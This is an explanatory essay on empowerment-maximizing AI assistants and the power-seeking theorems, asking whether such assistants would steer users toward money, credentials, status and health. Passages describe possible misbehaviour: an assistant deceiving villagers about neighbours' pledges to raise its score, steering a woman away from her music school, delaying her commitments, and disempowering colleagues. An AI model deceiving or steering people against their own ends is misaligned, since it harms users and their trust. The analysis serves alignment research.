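# Would an AI assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment push them toward money, credentials and status?

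## What does it mean for an assistant to maximize a person's empowerment?

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment is a measure of how much a person's available actions can determine what happens later. Someone with a car, some savings and a free afternoon has more of it than someone in a locked room. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire proposed the measure in 2005 as an all-purpose objective that animals and robots could pursue before they had any particular task. Several research groups have since proposed assistants that raise the empowerment of their human users. Such an assistant would try to put the user in a position to get whatever they turn out to want, without trying to work out what that is.

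Money, qualifications, connections, status and health are useful for many purposes, so an assistant that scores people by what they could do may rate these things highly. But a person who wants one particular thing may have little use for most of them.

### Ends, means and convergent goods

A final end is something a person wants for its own sake, and a means is something they want because of what it leads to. Suppose a woman wants, for its own sake, to run a music school in her village. Running the school is her particular end, and the lease on the old chapel, the teaching certificate and the piano tuner's phone number are means to it.

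Some means are useful for only a few ends. A piano tuner can help a pianist but not her neighbour, who wants to run marathons. Money and good health would help both of them. Means like these, which are useful for a wide range of final ends, are convergent goods.

The best-known statement of the underlying idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that certain instrumental values raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, reasoning better, having better technology and acquiring resources. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* summarizes the thesis as the claim that a wide range of ends have common means.

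Bostrom wrote about hypothetical superintelligent machines, but he also checked the idea against human beings. One of his examples is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do it, but failing to do it causes trouble that gets in the way of almost everything else. He also observes that people accumulate wealth far beyond their biological needs, much of it to gain status, mates, friends and influence. On this account, money is partly a means to other convergent goods.

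The thesis concerns an agent that already has a final goal and chooses its means to reach it. The goal determines how much of each means is worth having, so the agent has a reason to stop acquiring more. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own, and that when learning takes time and effort, it may prefer to know less. An assistant that does not know the person's goal has no such basis for deciding when to stop.

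### Why build an assistant that does not infer goals?

The more familiar design infers the person's goals. In an assistance game, a formal model of human–machine cooperation, both work toward the same reward, but only the human knows what it is, and the machine estimates it from what the human does. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment") that this estimate can fail because people do not choose in the roughly rational way the software assumes, or because the machine has the wrong list of candidate goals.

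They illustrate the second failure with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers door B, opens it, and leaves the person stuck. A robot that maximizes empowerment would instead open the doors that add to the places the person can reach. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so the robot would open B and C. The person could then go through C without the robot having to infer that goal.

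Long lists of possible goals cause trouble too. In a grid world that Du and colleagues simulated, a robot that was unsure which square the person was heading for could push a heavy block onto that square. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the robot no further evidence about where they wanted to go, so it never corrected its mistake. Du and colleagues grant that inference does better when the list of goals is short and correct. That is a substantial concession, because much everyday help meets this condition, such as when somebody asks for a train time.

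In harder cases, no list would be right. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that people may act badly by the standard of their own goals, may not know their goals, or may change them. They compare a good assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make important decisions and does not dictate the best outcome. The comparison also fits in a way they do not discuss, because parents who press a child toward a safe profession often give the same reason, that it will keep the child's options open.

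Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take the idea furthest. Their system holds no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. They argue that goals change and that behaviour is not enough to identify them. They hypothesize, but do not claim to have established, that such a system can still be both safe and useful. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the approach to language models, and commends empowerment because it leads an assistant to take "broadly useful actions that are helpful for the most people". The difficulty is that actions that help the most people may not help the person who is asking.

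### Channel capacity

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) gives the original formula for empowerment, which is taken from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The formula treats an agent's actions as a message it sends into the world, and what the agent later perceives as the message that arrives. A lot of the message gets through if different actions reliably produce different results, and none of it does if every action produces the same result.

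Write A for the action (or sequence of actions) and S for the later state. Then

capacity = the maximum, over all ways of choosing A, of H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the later state when the agent's action is unknown, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference is how much information the action gives about the later state. Taking the maximum over every possible pattern of action only scores the situation and does not predict what the agent will do.

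In the simplest case, the agent can bring about any of k distinct outcomes with certainty. Knowing the action then removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all k outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ k. Each doubling adds one bit, so two outcomes give 1 bit and eight give 3. Capacity is lower when actions are unreliable. If two actions each produce the intended one of two outcomes nine times in ten, it drops from 1 bit to about 0.53.

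A companion paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), calculates empowerment for a creature on an open grid that can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. It can reach 5 squares in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. Its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of each count, which gives 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits, so the score depends on the horizon, the number of steps considered. A creature with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result scores log₂ 1, which is zero.

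Klyubin and colleagues connected empowerment with money in the founding paper, where they wrote that "to a person more money means more opportunities and more options". They compared money to sugar for a bacterium and social rank for a chimpanzee. Each was too specific to serve as a universal objective, so their formula was an attempt to capture what all three had in common.

In the companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues go further and offer a rule of thumb for anyone who is unsure how to act, which is to prefer whatever brings more money, control and power, and a higher status. That condition makes it a rule for someone who has no settled aim. An assistant that declines to infer goals would also apply it to people whose aims may be settled, because the assistant is the one that doesn't know what to do. The paper's title contains a similar proviso, "all else being equal", which doesn't hold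 for the woman with her eye on the old chapel.

In his essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell writes that an artificial agent that optimizes for other people's empowerment will help them attain wealth, health, social status and influence, among other things. He regards this as good news because people's final values differ but the means useful for achieving them largely coincide, so an agent could serve everyone without a detailed model of anyone's values. Critics share his prediction about what the agent would favour, but it worries them.

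### The goal count

Channel capacity counts outcomes whether or not anybody could want them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximizing channel capacity can prefer to give a person broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal, even when an alternative would let the person attain every goal on the list. For example, twenty switches that control twenty lamps in an empty cellar offer 2²⁰ combinations, or 20 bits, while control over whether the music school opens counts as one bit.

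Heitzig and Potham therefore start from a list of possible ends. For each end on the list, they take the chance that the person would reach it if she pursued it. Then they add up the chances and take the logarithm:

goal count = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + C_N^ζ)

C₁ is the chance of reaching the first end, C₂ the chance of reaching the second, and so on through all N ends. When the exponent ζ (zeta) is 1, the formula is the logarithm of the sum of these chances. If k ends are certain and the rest are impossible, the result is log₂ k, the same as before.

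The chances include a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives less credit for ends that take longer to reach. They also depend on a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes, and this changes what an assistant would do. A longer menu of distinct options always increases channel capacity, but it can lower the goal count, because a fallible person facing more options picks the wrong one more often. Heitzig and Potham derive a best menu length of roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how accurately the person chooses. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19 options.

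Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1, so that reliable ends count for more than uncertain ones. Suppose one person has an even chance at each of four ends, and another can be sure of either of two. With ζ = 1, both sums come to 2, and both people score 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the value they favour, the four even chances contribute a quarter each, which sums to 1 and gives a score of 0 bits, while the two certainties still score 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who also allow ζ = 1, write that a small exponent favours breadth and a large one favours "peak capability".

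When ζ = 1, raising the woman's chance of achieving one end from 50% to 100% adds as much to the sum as giving her a 50% chance at one end that was previously out of reach. When ζ = 2, it adds as much as giving her a 50% chance at three such ends. A higher exponent therefore makes it more worthwhile to finish something, but it doesn't favor her school over any other end, since every end on the list earns the same credit.

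Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can itself distort the measure when some goals have many more variations than others. The list could have hundreds of entries for "own a car", one for each model, but only one for "run the village music school". Money would then look more empowering merely because of how somebody drew up the list.

Alexander Turner and co-authors introduced a related measure, POWER, which is the value an optimal agent could obtain from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

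### What the assistant compares

An assistant using any of these scores would predict the situation in which each possible action or recommendation would leave the person, and favour the ones that lead to high-scoring situations. Suppose an accountancy course would let the woman reach any of eight different ways of life with certainty, and an apprenticeship with the retiring music teacher would let her reach either of two with the same certainty. Ignoring delays, the course scores 3 bits and the apprenticeship 1. Those figures are the same whether she longs to run the school or has never thought of it, because neither channel capacity nor the goal count takes account of what she wants.

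The sum inside the goal count equals N times the average of its terms, so maximizing it is the same as maximizing average success, with the exponent applied, for a person who is equally likely to hold any end on the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give this interpretation in terms of a uniform prior. An assistant's goal prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the different ends a person might have. An assistant that uses the plain goal count behaves as though that prior were uniform, so its recommendations are not tailored to the particular person's ends.

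Money, credentials and status may or may not also suit the user. For someone who wants to build a chapel, accountancy may be the quickest way to pay for it. The question is when the assistant's objective would lead it to prefer situations rich in resources regardless of what the person wants, and when that preference would leave the person worse off. Prototypes have so far worked on tasks like clearing blocks from a simulated room and completing computer code. What commercial chatbots advise is a separate factual question.

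Steering a person means giving advice or taking action that moves them toward one course of life rather than another, which is different from changing what they want. The woman who takes the accountancy course on the assistant's recommendation may want to run a music school as much as ever. Bostrom draws the corresponding distinction for agents in general. They routinely revise their subgoals as they learn, but they have a reason to protect their final goals, since an agent that has lost a goal is less likely to achieve it. People are less protective of their final goals. In Bostrom's example, somebody who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even though they aren't yet fond of children. Ten years in an accountant's office might similarly change the woman's wish to run a music school.

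The goal count gives an assistant no direct reason to change a person's goals. It sums over the goals she might have, so replacing her actual goal with another doesn't change the score. This is an advantage over rewarding an assistant for satisfying her current wants, because that assistant could gain by making those wants easier to satisfy.

Not every version of empowerment has this advantage. Myers and colleagues compute a variant, effective empowerment, from the actions a person actually takes. If the woman always does the same thing in a given situation, her action carries no information and the score for that situation is zero, even if she could have done many other things. A change in her habits therefore does affect the score, and changing what she wants could be one way to change her habits.

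## What do the power-seeking theorems say, and do they apply to a helper?

To claim that money suits most goals, we need some way to count goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides one for artificial agents. It proves that in many environments, most goals would lead a machine that plans perfectly to seek control over its surroundings. The theorems concern power that an agent uses for its own goal. An empowerment assistant tries to increase someone else's power, so only part of the proof applies to it.

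### A world without rewards

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The model lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each, and the chance that each action leads to a particular state. It normally also has a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. Turner and colleagues remove the reward function and ask which actions would be best under each of the many reward functions that could take its place.

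POWER gives each state on this map a score. To compute it, one draws a reward function at random from some distribution, works out how much reward a perfect planner could collect from that state onward, and averages over many draws. In symbols:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward of s itself. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward of the current state, which the agent can't affect. The total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the fraction in front turns it into an average per step.

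Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A state the agent can never leave then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its current state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

A state's POWER score depends on the distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution contains only reward functions that reward shutdown alone, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Similarly, if the distribution contained only the goal of running a village music school, the woman who wants the chapel would have the most POWER once the school was open.

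Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to channel capacity partly because channel capacity is measured at a single future moment. They describe two positions that have equal channel capacity at every horizon, even though an early choice restricts a later one in the first position. POWER is generally higher in the second, where the agent can make both choices freely.

POWER has its own weakness when the agent is a person, because it assumes the agent always finds the best course of action. Turner and colleagues admit that this gives strange results. Some lottery ticket would win, so by this measure anyone who can choose a ticket has the power to win the lottery. They sketch a version based on the plans an agent knows how to make, which is closer to the goal count's model of fallible people.

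### Why most goals favour the larger branch

Suppose an agent stands at a fork where the left path leads to one end state and the right path leads to three. The agent can't return to the fork, and it stays in whichever end state it reaches. The rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the discount factor is close to 1, so small differences in arrival time hardly matter. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on the right with probability 3/4.

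The general proof doesn't need independent rewards. It pairs the single end on the left with any one of the ends on the right, so the right branch contains a copy of the left branch plus two spare ends. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the paired ends moves the high reward to the right and makes right the better choice. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left, and the two spare ends make it more.

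Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards. Four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. Each arrangement counts equally in the vote, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses Pac-Man as an example. A player caught by a ghost enters a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them differ greatly from the game's own scoring.

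These proofs don't involve money or other resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with a discount factor near 1 would accumulate resources, but they acknowledge that this is an extrapolation. They also caution that their results cover only optimal agents in finite worlds the agent can fully observe, and that software that learns is rarely optimal.

A move to a state with more POWER also isn't always the best move for most goals. In one of their examples, a long route leads to a state with access to three ends and a POWER of 3/4, while a short route leads to a state with access to two of those ends and a POWER of 2/3. The short route is best for two thirds of reward functions because it reaches their best end sooner. POWER is still higher on the long route because it averages over how much each reward function gains or loses. The long route only slightly delays the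 majority, while the short route keeps the remaining third from their best end. An assistant that maximized POWER would send everyone by the long route. That may be reasonable when the delay is slight, but a detour through a qualification can take years.

### How much is one more option worth?

If a person can reach any of k ends directly and stay there, and the rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, POWER has a simple formula. The chance that all k rewards fall below some level x is x^k. The average of the largest reward is therefore the area under 1 − x^k between 0 and 1, which gives

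POWER = k/(k + 1)

Going from one end to two adds 0.167, but going from nine to ten adds only 0.009. Channel capacity and the plain goal count both equal log₂ k here, so doubling the number of ends always adds one bit.

| Ends within reach | POWER with uniform rewards | log₂ k, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 3 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 4 |
| 32 | 0.970 | 5 |

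The logarithm also grows more slowly as ends are added, with the tenth adding only 0.15 bits, but it has no upper limit. POWER with uniform rewards can never exceed 1, so a person who can reach eight ends already has most of the POWER possible.

The pressure to accumulate therefore depends on the measure, and so does the willingness to take risks to gain more options. Suppose a person with 8 ends within reach could take a gamble with even odds of leaving them with 32 or 2. An assistant that maximizes the expected value of log₂ k would be indifferent, since both choices average 3 bits. One that maximizes expected POWER would advise against the gamble, which averages 0.82 compared with 0.89 for staying put. One that maximizes the expected number of ends would recommend the gamble, because it averages 17 ends instead of 8.

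### From an agent's own power to somebody else's

For the agents in these theorems, power is a means to some other goal. A machine whose best end lies on the right goes right, stays there, and loses nothing by giving up the other two ends. Power isn't part of that machine's goal, so Turner and colleagues needed a theorem to show that it would seek power. An empowerment assistant's goal is to increase the person's power, so we can predict without a theorem that it will try to do so.

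The theorems still give the assistant information about the world. They identify states that have high POWER and show that most goals, counted by rearrangement, would favour those states. This is a partial defence for steering a person toward them. If the assistant knows nothing about her, and she is equally likely to want each of the four ends, then sending her to the right will suit her three times in four. But if the end on the left is the music school she wants, the advice is wrong for her, and she could easily have told the assistant what she wanted.

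Seeking power as a means and seeking it as the objective also lead to different choices about when a person should commit herself. Her POWER is 3/4 while all three ends on the right are open to her, and it drops to 1/2 when she settles in one of them for good, even if that is the end she always wanted. By the plain goal count, she drops from 1.58 bits to zero. A planner pursuing her own goal would settle as soon as she could, but an assistant that scores her future states by how much they leave open has a reason to delay.

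*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* names this as perhaps the main risk of the approach. For example, a family that decides to have a child has fewer choices about where to go on holiday. Myers and colleagues don't want assistants to get in the way of families having children, but nothing in their objective specifically prevents it.

### A guarantee for long horizons

The same paper also contains a theorem in the assistant's favour. Myers and colleagues prove that, when the discount factor is close enough to 1,

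√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is the person's effective empowerment, which is how much information her actual actions carry about later states, summed over time with discounting. J is the reward she obtains, averaged over all the reward functions she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. β measures how reliably she picks the better action, and e is the constant approximately equal to 2.718.

Rearranging the formula gives a minimum for the average reward. If β is 5 and E is 1 (in natural-logarithm units), the average reward is at least 0.54. If E rises to 2, it is at least 0.77. An assistant that raises people's effective empowerment therefore also raises the minimum for their average reward.

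The proof relies on the fact that, over a long enough horizon, an observer can learn about the distant future from a person's present action only by learning what she wants. Her actions therefore can't carry more information about the distant future than about her goal. They reveal her goal only to the extent that they affect how well she achieves it, since someone who gains nothing by choosing one action over another picks at random. High effective empowerment is thus evidence that she gains something from her choices.

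Myers and colleagues believe this result is the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward. But it only guarantees a minimum for the average reward, and the average can fall even as that minimum rises. For example, average reward could drop from 0.9 to 0.8 while the guaranteed minimum rose from 0.54 to 0.77. The average is also taken over all possible goals, so the result guarantees nothing for a person with one particular goal.

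The theorem also rests on an assumption about what people want. Myers and colleagues suppose, roughly, that every way of dividing a fixed total of the person's reward among the states of the world is equally likely.

Human goals aren't spread uniformly like this. A state in such a model is a complete description of the world, down to the colour of the cups in the music school's kitchen. Under a uniform spread, the rewards for "school open, blue cups" and "school open, white cups" are as unrelated to each other as either is to the reward for having no school. The woman cares about the school and hardly notices the cups, so her rewards for those two states go up and down together. People's wants also cluster. Many people want children or a home of their own, and almost nobody wants to spend their life rearranging gravel, even though gravel can be arranged in a great many ways.

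Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for other distributions of goals if it includes a correction term favouring the states people are more likely to want. To calculate that term, an assistant for real people would need an estimate of what people in general want, though not of what this particular user wants. Making that estimate would bring back some of the modelling that the method was meant to avoid.

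The theorem also requires that every state can be reached given enough time. The proof relies on this to make the direct effect of any early choice fade in the distant future, but at the fork in Turner and colleagues' argument, the effect of the choice never fades. Decisions about children, or about which years to spend on training, resemble the fork more closely, and advice matters a good deal in such decisions.

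### Does usefulness lead to pursuit?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) criticizes the use of these theorems to argue that AI will disempower humanity. His objections carry different weight when the AI is a helper.

Thorstad separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A pure empowerment objective includes no other values to weigh against the usefulness of money, so an agent with that objective would pursue whatever is useful for many goals. Thorstad also complains that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, when what matters is what designers will choose to build. The designers of an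 empowerment assistant have already chosen to make usefulness the objective.

Another of Thorstad's objections applies fully to helpers. He points out that an agent with definite beliefs about its reward acts on those beliefs and has no separate reason to care what would be best under most rearrangements of them. The same is true of an assistant with a prior over goals. The number of conceivable goals that favour a state affects the assistant's advice only if its designer has spread the prior over those goals.

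Thorstad also shows how much the counting depends on how the states are modelled. In his Dreamland problem, a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does things like count sheep and can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every other branch, and the theorem that predicted machines would avoid shutdown now predicts that they will tend to go and count sheep. Thorstad is sympathetic to the reply that a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that reply requires judging what the states are worth, which the counting argument was supposed to avoid. Measuring a person's empowerment raises the same problem, since the cellar full of lamps scores 20 bits for having many states, even though the differences between them hardly matter to the person.

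In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests instrumental convergence by a different method. Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from the space of all possible desires, and asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others. Gallow finds that it does, with biases including one toward choices that leave less to chance and one toward keeping one's present desires. Thorstad, summarizing the results, adds a bias toward preserving options and repeats Gallow's warning that this is not a bias toward making options as likely as possible to remain. Accumulating money isn't on the list, so an argument that an assistant will push people toward money needs facts about what money does in the world as well as the mathematics of random goals.

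### Choices that power cannot rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis and proves where it stops holding. He describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent gains power when this set grows. If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus new ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If its set also extends the smaller one in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it. Tarsney suggests that money might work like this, because it can raise the chance of success at any goal, though he says this involves quite a bit of idealization.

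Tarsney quotes Gallow's complaint that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful, since an extra ability can never be a disadvantage if it requires no sacrifice. He replies that his results are still informative because they imply that agents may accept sacrifices or risks to gain power. But he concedes that in most real choices, each option closes off something another leaves open. An accountancy course, for example, would take years that the woman could have spent with the retiring music teacher, and neither option includes everything the other offers.

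An option that offers more lotteries isn't always more likely to be chosen. In one of Tarsney's examples, a fixed option gives outcome A a chance of 1/2, B a chance of 1/3 and C a chance of 1/6. A flexible option offers a choice of two lotteries. The first gives A a chance of 1/3 and B a chance of 1/2, the second gives A 1/6 and B 2/3, and both leave C at 1/6. An agent that prefers A to B will take the fixed option, and one that prefers B to A will take the flexible one. If an agent's goals are random, the two preferences are equally likely, so it is equally likely to take either option.

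Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of options by power can reliably predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. His proof compares a protective option and a boosting option, each with the same ten possible outcomes. The protective option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The boosting option lets the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each.

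Suppose an agent is easy to please, so that nine of the ten outcomes are worth 1 to it and the other is worth nothing. It expects 1 from protection and 11/12 from boosting. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the other nine worth nothing, expects 1/9 from protection and 1/4 from boosting. The two agents rank the options in opposite ways, so which option is better depends on what the agent values. Similarly, a person who could be happy in most lives has good reason to want savings that keep them out of destitution, while a person with a single passion may do better with whatever makes success at it more likely.

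Tarsney thinks this matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost every goal. It matters more in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to that much power, and pursuing power can mean giving up a quiet private life. Users of an assistant face this more ordinary kind of choice.

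A numerical measure ranks the two options anyway. Suppose the goal count uses the ten outcomes as its list of ends, with the exponent ζ set to 1. Protection lets the person give any single end a chance of 1/9, so the ten chances sum to 1.11 and the score is 0.15 bits. Boosting raises that chance to 1/4, for a sum of 2.5 and a score of 1.32 bits. The goal count ranks boosting higher, as the hard-to-please agent does, because it scores each end as though it were the only thing the person wanted. If the list instead held ten ends of the form "avoid this outcome", the chances would sum to 10 under protection and 9.17 under boosting, so protection would rank higher.

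How much an assistant gains by adding options also depends on what we assume about the person's goals. Suppose there are 20 possible outcomes, and the person can choose the best of the k within her reach. The average value of her position depends on what she might want.

| What the person might want | Value of k ends | Gain from the 2nd end | Gain from the 10th end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each end is worth anything from 0 to 1, independently | k/(k + 1) | 0.167 | 0.009 |
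| One end is worth 1, the rest nothing | k/20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One end is worth nothing, the rest 1 | 0.95 for one end, 1 for more | 0.05 | 0 |
| The ends share a fixed total of 1, in any proportions | (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/20 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

If only one unknown end matters, the tenth option is worth as much as the second, so an assistant has reason to keep collecting options until it has all 20. If the person is easy to please, the assistant can stop at two. The last row applies Myers and colleagues' assumption to the 20 ends. In that row, once k is large, each doubling of k adds roughly the same amount, much as it does to log₂ k, so a logarithmic score suits people whose goals follow that pattern.

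All four rows describe somebody whose goals the assistant doesn't know. For the woman who wants only to run a music school, the value is 1 if the school is among the k ends and 0 if it isn't, and the other 19 ends add nothing.

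## Which goods would such an assistant favour?

Applying the theorems to real goods requires looking at what each good lets a person do. In *Empowerment — an Introduction*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) observe that most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. They think the same reasoning explains why people would rather be rich, healthy and free than poor, sick and imprisoned, since wealth, health and freedom each leave a person better prepared for whatever comes. Cannell's list in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* includes wealth, health, status, influence, knowledge, immortality and power. Neither list includes degrees, debt or free time, so predictions about those are inferences from the formulas.

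### Money

Money raises a person's score because she can exchange it for many other means. How quickly it does so depends on what she buys. If the number of ends within her reach grows in proportion to her wealth, going from £100,000 to £200,000 adds one bit to the plain goal count, and the next bit takes another £200,000. An assistant using POWER has even less reason to keep increasing her wealth, because that measure levels off.

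Heitzig and Potham write in a footnote that a person's power in bits could plausibly rise linearly with money, without diminishing returns, if she can pay other people to make independent choices in her favour. For example, if £1,000 pays somebody to settle one yes-or-no question the way she wants, £10,000 gives her control over ten such questions. Those ten questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, or 10 bits, and the next £10,000 adds another 10 bits. An assistant that measured power this way would have as much reason to pursue the hundredth £1,000 as the first. But the calculation holds only if people can be hired at a constant price and every combination of answers counts as a separate end.

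Money adds nothing when what she needs isn't for sale, and earning it takes time. A naive channel capacity calculation can also give money no value, through the same flaw that POWER has with lottery tickets. Cannell points out that there is a string of characters anyone could type into a computer today to gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The calculation treats everyone as already having this fortune, so an assistant that used it would have little reason to help anyone earn a living. The goal count avoids this problem because a person's actual chance of finding the string is practically zero.

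The prediction that an assistant would favour money is therefore strong when empowerment is measured using people's real abilities. Klyubin and colleagues and Cannell both make this prediction. Whether the assistant would keep pushing for more money once the person is comfortable depends on what more money can buy.

### Credentials

A degree or licence raises the score mainly when a law or an employer requires it for an occupation, and the time it takes to earn reduces the gain. Suppose a woman could settle into any of four ways of life within a year, could reach twelve others only by first taking a four-year course, and would succeed at whichever she pursued. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year and ζ = 2, each year of delay cuts a way of life's contribution to the goal count to 81% of what it was.

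The twelve gated ends count even before she decides whether to enrol, because she could take the course if she wanted one of them. Her score is log₂(4 × 0.81 + 12 × 0.81⁵), or 2.89 bits. If she enrols and her debts make it impractical to leave early, the four nearby ends are also five years away, and her score falls to log₂(16 × 0.81⁵), or 2.48 bits. It recovers as graduation gets closer.

| Time since enrolling | Score if she enrols | Score if she keeps the choice open |
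|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 2.48 bits | 2.89 bits |
| 1 year | 2.78 bits | 2.89 bits |
| 2 years | 3.09 bits | 2.89 bits |
| 3 years | 3.39 bits | 2.89 bits |
| 4 years (graduation) | 3.70 bits | 2.89 bits |

An assistant that looked only one year ahead would advise against the course. One that added up her yearly scores would recommend it if it looked at least three years ahead.

The example so far assumes that studying permanently rules out none of her options. If two of her original four ends disappear while she is away, perhaps because the old music teacher has retired, she still graduates with 3.50 bits. The assistant would therefore recommend the course even though she would lose those two ends, and even if the music school was one of them. Debt can reverse the advice, because her repayments may rule out the lower-paid ways of life. She then scores higher as a graduate than she did before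 enrolling only if she can still afford at least ten of the sixteen.

Specialized qualifications do worse. If the four-year course opened only one new occupation, her score would rise from 1.84 bits to 2.02 after graduation, but if one of her original four ends disappeared in the meantime, it would fall to 1.70. An assistant of this kind would therefore tend to prefer a general degree to a narrow licence. The prediction for credentials depends on the gate, the length of the course, the debt and the breadth of the qualification. It is an inference from Heitzig and Potham's formula, which they don't apply to education.

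### Connections and status

Cannell argues that much of a person's control over the future depends on what other agents do, so influence over them is worth having. Having a friend who would lend her a van adds to the woman's power in much the same way as owning one, except that the assistant has to predict what the friend will do.

In Heitzig and Potham's formula, a person's chance of reaching an end depends on a model of how everyone else behaves. The model averages over all the goals other people might have, and it can include social norms. A favour owed to the woman would count if the model predicts that people return favours. The music teacher's fondness for her would count only if the assistant's description of the world includes it, and fondness is harder to include than a bank balance.

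An assistant without such a model may damage the connections it should be protecting. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and the best time slots for a manager, making it harder for her colleagues to organize their own work. The assistant may treat their lost flexibility as part of the environment. If it also fails to predict that annoyed colleagues will do her fewer favours, it will overestimate how much the bookings help her.

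A detailed model of other people creates a different risk, deception. Heitzig and Potham expect that their system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave when accurate beliefs would make everyone less likely to reach their goals. For example, it might falsely tell each villager that the neighbours have already promised money for the music school. If they all then contributed, the deception would have raised the score.

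Status changes how other people treat its holder. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a high-ranking chimpanzee, which has more choice of mates. Status is also relative, so an assistant that raised all its users equally would not change their standing relative to one another. It also removes some options, since a well-known person finds it harder to live privately. The prediction for connections depends on a good model of other people. The prediction for status is weaker, because prestige adds to the score only if people would act differently because of it.

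### Health

Death reduces every version of empowerment to zero. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling death by assuming that all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect, which makes its channel capacity zero. Staying alive therefore protects everything else that contributes to empowerment. Health also preserves the actions available to a person, since someone with a bad hip can't choose to walk up a hill.

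In Heitzig and Potham's model (*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, 2025), how accurately a person chooses can vary with her situation, so the assistant also has a reason to move her into situations where she chooses better. They don't discuss sleep, pain or alcohol, but the same reasoning could easily lead an assistant to keep urging her to sleep more, treat her pain and drink less.

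How much of a woman's yearly score such an assistant would give up to extend her life depends on how heavily it weights future years. Suppose it adds up her yearly scores, gives each year 99% of the weight of the year before, and counts nothing after her death. Forty more years of life are then worth 33.1 times her yearly score, and fifty are worth 39.5 times. To gain the extra ten years, the assistant would accept a cut of up to 16% in her score every year. If she starts with eight ways of life within reach, or 3 bits, the largest cut is equivalent to permanently losing more than two of them. With a yearly weight of 95%, the largest acceptable cut is under 6%, and with 80% it is close to zero.

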